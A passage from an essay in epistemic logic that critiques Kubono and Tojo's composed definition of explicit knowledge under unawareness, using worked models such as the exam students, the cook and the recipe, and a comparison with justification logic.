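Kubono concludes that a state in the lattice already includes somebody's viewpoint, because it belongs to a space with a particular vocabulary. In the 2025 logic, a world has no viewpoint of its own, so the operator [≈] has to supply one. "Implicit knowledge" therefore means something different in the two settings.

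The translation, however, does not give a unique result in the exam model. Under Kubono's definition, we find an agent's implicit set at a merged state by picking a world from that state, taking the worlds accessible from it and projecting them into the poorer space. In b's vocabulary, w and v merge into one state. If we pick w, her implicit set contains only that state. If we pick v, it also contains the state that comes from u. The definition therefore works only for models where the choice of world makes no difference. The table of Holmes's possibilities raised the same difficulty in Galanis's discussion of the lattice.

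The composed and conjunctive definitions agree about plain facts in models where, whenever two worlds look the same to the agent, her information at each leaves open the same possibilities, as described in her own vocabulary. In these models, every chain from w ends at a world that agrees with some world accessible from w on everything she is aware of. A plain fact that she implicitly knows and is aware of must therefore be true at the end of every chain.

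Belardinelli and Schipper's own translation does handle the exam model, because it doesn't merge worlds. Each vocabulary gets separate copies of w and v, even if it can't express the difference between them. Student b considers only the copy of w possible, so she explicitly knows that x is 30 degrees, as the conjunctive definition says. Kubono leaves a formal comparison of explicit knowledge in the two frameworks to later work.

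## How far the composed definition fits the examples

Under the composed definition, student b doesn't know the answer because of v, a world that her information rules out. At v the two angles don't add up to 60 degrees, and she can't tell whether x is 30. The modeller has to include v and decide what she would know there, so an obvious first test is to leave v out.

### With and without the extra worlds

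In a model with a single world, w, where p<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>4</sub> are both true, an agent who is aware only of p<sub>4</sub> explicitly knows p<sub>4</sub>, because the composed relation can't lead to any other world. She knows it as b did in the one-world model that separated this logic from Fagin and Halpern's.

Like b, this agent is unaware of p<sub>3</sub>, and she implicitly knows p<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>3</sub> → p<sub>4</sub>. Kubono and Tojo have removed the law that awareness of the conclusion is enough, but their logic doesn't contain the opposite law, that someone who is unaware of a premise she needs does not explicitly know the conclusion. It can't contain that law, because no sentence of their language expresses that she *needs* p<sub>3</sub> to get to p<sub>4</sub>. The logic therefore allows the exam verdict but doesn't require it.

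The exam model adds an answer to a further question. If the two angles had not added up to 60 degrees, would she still have been able to tell that x is 30? For b the answer is no. For student c, who solved the problem last week and remembers only the result, the answer is yes. Both are aware of p<sub>2</sub>, f<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>4</sub> but not of p<sub>3</sub>, and we can give them these cells:

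| Agent | Cells of ~ | Worlds the composed relation links to w | Explicitly knows p<sub>4</sub> at w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student b | {w}, {v, u} | w, v, u | no |
| Student c | {w}, {v}, {u} | w, v | yes |
| Agent in the one-world model | {w} | w | yes |

The conjunctive definition has to treat b and c alike, but the composed definition can distinguish them because it also uses their information at inaccessible worlds. The one-world model also suits c. Her proof no longer plays any part in how she knows the answer, so the model can leave out the world where a step of the proof fails. A logic that required the exam verdict whenever someone did not have a premise in mind would be wrong about anyone who still knows a result after forgetting its proof.

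But the model gives the right answer about b only because its builder had already judged that b's grasp of p<sub>4</sub> depends on p<sub>3</sub>, and linked v to u for that reason. In the shop owners example, it is at least clear what the builder has to imagine, since there could easily have been no cheap supplier, but in the exam example the builder has to imagine a triangle that can't exist.

The model also has to include enough worlds. Suppose b once learned two proofs, one through p<sub>3</sub> and one through some other fact r, and has neither in mind. Her information settles p<sub>4</sub> at any world where p<sub>3</sub> or r is true. If p<sub>3</sub> or r is true at every world in the model, every chain from w stays among worlds where x is 30 degrees, and b counts as explicitly knowing the answer. To get the right result, we need a world where p<sub>3</sub> and r are both false and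 p<sub>4</sub> is still true, because her information leaves p<sub>4</sub> open only there.

Adding worlds to a model can remove explicit knowledge of plain facts but cannot create it, as long as the old worlds keep their facts, awareness sets and links. This is because every chain in the smaller model is still a chain in the larger one.

### Worlds that agree on every fact

An agent's explicit and implicit knowledge can differ even when she is aware of every atomic proposition. As we have seen, this can happen when two worlds agree on every atomic proposition, and the example of the cook and a friend shows how easily such worlds arise. Kubono and Tojo nevertheless list among the properties of their logic that the two coincide for such an agent, as they ought to if she is aware of every premise. Kubono had already explained implicit knowledge in 2024 as what an agent would know if she were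 aware of everything.

The friend is in the next room and doesn't know whether the cook has started reading the recipe. To represent her uncertainty, we need worlds where the cook has read it and worlds where she hasn't:

- At w, the actual world, the recipe calls for garlic (g) and the cook has read the line.
- At v, it calls for garlic and she hasn't read the line.
- At u, it doesn't call for garlic and she hasn't read the line.

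The three worlds agree on every atomic proposition except g. The cook's cells are {w} and {v, u}, and we let her be aware of everything.

From w, she can access only w itself, so she implicitly knows g. But w ≈ v, since only her information differs between them, and v ~ u, so the composed relation links w to u, where g is false.

So the cook has just read that the recipe calls for garlic and is aware of everything, yet she does not explicitly know that it calls for garlic. If we delete v and u, which are in the model only because of the friend's doubts, she does know it.

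The claim holds again if worlds that agree on every atomic proposition must lie in the same cell of ~. For an agent who is aware of everything, ≈ links exactly those worlds. Each ≈ move is then also a ~ move, so any chain of moves reduces to a single ~ move. The composed relation therefore equals ~, and E equals I.

An easy way to meet the condition is to use a proposition that distinguishes w from v. Let r be "the cook has read the line", true only at w. If she is aware of r, then ≈ no longer links w to v, and she explicitly knows g. But a person reading a cookbook thinks about garlic, not about her own reading. If she has only g in mind, then w ≈ v and she doesn't explicitly know that the recipe calls for garlic. To know things explicitly, she would have to keep in mind how she learned each of them, and the same demand makes forgotten evidence a problem for internalists.

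A worse problem for the composed definition is that it cannot distinguish the cook from b. Replacing r with p<sub>3</sub> and g with p<sub>4</sub> turns the cook's model into the exam model (p<sub>2</sub> and f<sub>3</sub> are true at all three worlds there, so they play no part). The cells and the gaps in awareness are the same, so any definition that uses only these ingredients must give the same result for both. But b lacks a premise, while the cook lacks nothing, since r is only the circumstance that brought her the information. Accessibility represents a fact that someone reasons from in the same way as a fact that explains how she came to be informed.

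The difficulty grows as worlds are added to the model. Suppose that for every assignment of truth values and every awareness set, we include a world where the agent has learned nothing, and that all such worlds with the same awareness set lie in one cell. From any world, ≈ leads to one of these worlds with the same facts, and ~ leads from there to every assignment. The agent then explicitly knows no plain fact except tautologies. The definition gives sensible results only if whoever builds the model leaves out most of the ways the agent's information might have been different.

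### Something she may have forgotten

As we saw, ¬Iφ ∧ Aφ → E¬Iφ, which Kubono and Tojo list as valid, fails at v, the world with an impossible triangle in the exam model. It also fails in an ordinary case. The cook is wondering whether there is cream in the fridge (p). Let q be "my flatmate hasn't sent me a message about cream", which she isn't thinking about.

| World | p | q | Cell of ~ |
|---|---|---|---|
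| w | true | true | {w, v} |
| v | false | true | {w, v} |
| u | true | false | {u} |

1. At w her information leaves v open, where p is false. So she does not implicitly know p, and she is aware of it.
2. At u the flatmate's message tells her that there is cream, so there she implicitly knows p.
3. She is aware only of p, which is true at both w and u. So w ≈ u.
4. The composed relation links w to a world where ¬Ip is false. At w she does not explicitly know ¬Ip.

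I think the principle ought to fail. At u the cook read the message yesterday but has forgotten it. At w there was no message. In both cases she can't say whether there is cream, and she can't rule out that she was told and could be reminded. By the weak form of negative introspection, she explicitly knows that she doesn't explicitly know. The conjunctive definition makes the stronger principle valid, because implicit ignorance is always implicitly known. It therefore implies that she knows she has no forgotten information about the cream. The composed definition handles this case better than its list of properties suggests.

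A third listed law, Iφ ∧ Aφ → [≈]φ, holds when φ is a plain fact and fails when φ is about implicit knowledge. At w in the exam model, b implicitly knows Ip<sub>4</sub> and is aware of it, but w ≈ v and Ip<sub>4</sub> is false at v, so [≈]Ip<sub>4</sub> is false at w.

All three slips come from overlooking that ≈ can link worlds where the agent's information differs. They have little effect on the rest of the paper. The proofs of completeness and expressive power don't use these laws, and since the axioms are sound, nobody can derive the laws from them. The claims are in the December 2025 preprint. Kubono's 2026 paper, which cites the article as accepted, keeps the same models and ≈ and doesn't revisit the claims.

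### Everything in view and still no answer

The definition doesn't distinguish student a from the classmate who has every fact in mind but can't see how they fit together. The classmate is aware of p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub>, f<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>4</sub>, so for her ≈ links each world only to itself, and her cells are the same as everyone else's. Her model is therefore the same as student a's, and the definition implies that she explicitly knows p<sub>4</sub>.

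Choosing different worlds can't help here. If she explicitly knows the three facts and the conditional that leads from them to p<sub>4</sub>, then the facts and the conditional are true at every world the composed relation reaches, and so is p<sub>4</sub>. We could add an accessible world where the three facts hold and x is not 30 degrees. But then she doesn't know the conditional even implicitly, and a teacher who told her to put the three facts together would be giving her new information.

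Kubono and Tojo set aside the chess player, but that doesn't exclude the classmate, who has stopped thinking, as b has, and was one step from the answer. To exclude her, they have to set aside every missing inference, however short, including Nora's sum.

### Comparing facts and comparing knowledge

Speculative knowledge also accounts for what an agent can't distinguish because of unawareness, but it doesn't give the verdict in the exam example. Kubono and Tojo attribute the difference to whether a definition captures this indistinguishability at the level of worlds or of models, and leave the formal comparison for later. The exam model illustrates the difference.

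The relation ≈ compares two worlds of one model only by their awareness sets and atomic facts, and it relates w and v for b. Kubono and Tojo liken a move along ≈ to the free moves of automata theory, which a machine can make without reading any input. An awareness bisimulation also compares the worlds accessible from each world. If w matched v relative to the propositions that b is aware of, then u, which is accessible from v, would have to match some world accessible from w. The only candidate is w itself, but p<sub>4</sub> is true at w and false at u. So w doesn't match v, and v doesn't prevent b from speculatively knowing p<sub>4</sub>.

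Speculative knowledge ranges over matching worlds in all models, so a builder can't change what an agent speculatively knows by leaving out worlds that her information rules out. No operator with this stability gives the right answer about both b and c. At w, b's model and c's model are bisimilar even in the ordinary, stricter sense, since in both the only accessible world is w, with the same facts and the same awareness set. An operator that gives the same answer at bisimilar worlds must therefore give the same answer for both students. To distinguish them, either the definition has to depend on inaccessible worlds, as the composed one does, or the models have to contain something more than worlds, accessibility and awareness.

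### Changing the relation

We could redefine ≈ so that, besides the existing condition on facts, it links two worlds only if the agent implicitly knows the same sentences in her vocabulary at both. All three faulty laws then become valid. But explicit knowledge is once more implicit knowledge plus awareness, and b knows the answer. Suppose that Iφ and Aφ are true at w. Iφ stays true along every ~ move because accessibility is an equivalence relation, and along every ≈ move by the new definition. So φ is true at the end of every chain, and Eφ is true at w.

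It seems fairer to compare what an agent *explicitly* knows, since her implicit knowledge may be hidden from her. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define two situations as the same for an agent when she explicitly knows the same things in both and explicitly considers the same things possible. The definition leaves out the facts at the two worlds, which can differ without her noticing. They prove that, when each world has finitely many accessible worlds, two situations are the same for her exactly when a version of awareness bisimulation links them.

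They have already fixed what explicit knowledge is, though. If we are still trying to define it, the comparison runs in a circle, and in the exam model the circle has two solutions:

- Suppose w and v look the same to b. Then the chain reaches u, and she explicitly knows p<sub>4</sub> at neither w nor v. Her explicit knowledge is the same at both, as we supposed.
- Suppose they don't look the same. Then no chain leads from w to u, and she explicitly knows p<sub>4</sub> at w but not at v. So her explicit knowledge differs, as we supposed.

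The first solution is the composed definition and the second is the conjunctive one. Whether two worlds look the same to an agent can't decide between the definitions, because each makes its own answer true. The case for the composed definition has to rest on what b can do, and she can't answer the question.

### Restricting the models

Requiring worlds with the same atomic facts to share a cell repairs only the claim about full awareness. The one-world model and the exam model both satisfy this condition, so it doesn't resolve the exam example. The three worlds in the cream example satisfy it too.

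A stricter rule gives each agent a fixed list of plain sentences whose truth value she has learned. The model has a world for every assignment of truth values to the atomic propositions, and ~ links two worlds when every sentence on her list has the same truth value at both. Student b's list contains p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub>, f<sub>3</sub> and (p<sub>2</sub> ∧ p<sub>3</sub> ∧ f<sub>3</sub>) → p<sub>4</sub>. At v and u, p<sub>2</sub> and f<sub>3</sub> are true, p<sub>3</sub> is false, and the conditional is true because p<sub>3</sub> is false, so v and u share a cell. At w, p<sub>3</sub> is true, so w is in a different cell. The rule therefore gives the same cells as the exam model, and the extra worlds don't change the verdict on p<sub>4</sub>. Student c's list also contains p<sub>4</sub>, which separates v from u, so she knows the answer.

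The rule handles the cook correctly too. Her list contains g but not r, so it makes no difference whether she has the reading in mind. The rule also avoids leaving out a world where two premises are false at once, because it includes every assignment.

It has two drawbacks. The first is that the list is the same at every world, so we can't represent the friend who is unsure what the cook has read, and if we let the list vary, the trouble with full awareness returns. The second is that the form of the list matters. Someone who has learned p and q as separate items explicitly knows q even when p is out of mind, but someone who has learned the single item p ∧ q doesn't, because at a world where p is false and q is true, that item is false and leaves q open. One can defend this, since she would have to infer q from a sentence she can't currently entertain. But then the list, which is much like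 a belief base, largely determines what she explicitly knows, and the two relations are a roundabout way of computing what follows from the part of it she can use.

### Recording the derivation

Justification logic, which grew out of Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs, records the evidence itself. Instead of "the agent knows φ", its language has formulas t:φ, where the term t represents evidence for the proposition φ (*The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics*, 2017). Under the application axiom, the counterpart of closure under known implication, if s is evidence for φ → ψ and t is evidence for φ, then s·t is evidence for ψ. *Tableau Proof Systems for Justification Logics* (2014) adds further operations, such as a sum s + t. It also describes models that have no worlds, only truth values for the atomic propositions and a function that assigns to each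 term the formulas it supports, so the question of which inaccessible worlds to include does not arise. In the multi-agent system of *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* (Bucheli, Kuznets and Studer, 2010), each agent has her own evidence terms, and the models combine evidence with possible worlds.

In the exam, let x, y and z be b's evidence for p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and f<sub>3</sub>, and let k be her evidence for the conditional, written as p<sub>2</sub> → (p<sub>3</sub> → (f<sub>3</sub> → p<sub>4</sub>)). Three applications give

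((k·x)·y)·z : p<sub>4</sub>.

We can now state the requirement that Kubono and Tojo started from. An agent explicitly knows φ when she has a term for φ and is aware of every sentence used along the way. Student b's only term for p<sub>4</sub> uses p<sub>3</sub>, so she doesn't know the answer. Student a has the same term and is aware of everything in it. Student c has another term, her memory m, with m:p<sub>4</sub>. And the cook has evidence for g, obtained by reading, that doesn't have r as a premise. The cook and b, whom the composed definition couldn't tell apart, now come out differently. (The check has to follow the derivation step by step, because one term may support several formulas and not all of them need be used.)

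Terms alone don't help with missing inferences. Nora has evidence for m (the sides are 9 and 12 metres), m → s and s → d, so by the application axiom there is a term for d, the length of the diagonal, before she has done any arithmetic. Theorems have evidence too, because justification logic represents its own proofs as terms, a property called internalization. If having a term means only that one exists, the agent is as omniscient as before. We also need a list of the terms she has actually constructed, to which she adds the term for s and then the term for d as she does the arithmetic. With both the list and the awareness requirement, the approach gives the right answer for b, the classmate and Nora.

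The definition handles forgetting less well. A month after the exam, student a still knows that x was 30 degrees but has forgotten everything about the angles. Her old term uses p<sub>3</sub>, so by the rule she no longer knows the answer, unless we give her a new term for her memory of it, as we did for c. The logic does not specify when a memory counts as evidence in its own right, so we have to decide that ourselves.

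The account of Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada, which requires only that an agent has accepted a proposition and has it in mind, needs no such adjustment. It gives the right answer about Nora and all the students so far, with much less machinery. It falls short for a student who guesses that x is 30 degrees, becomes convinced of it, and happens to be right. She has accepted p<sub>4</sub> and is aware of it, so on this account she explicitly knows it, although a record of derivations would contain no term for her guess.
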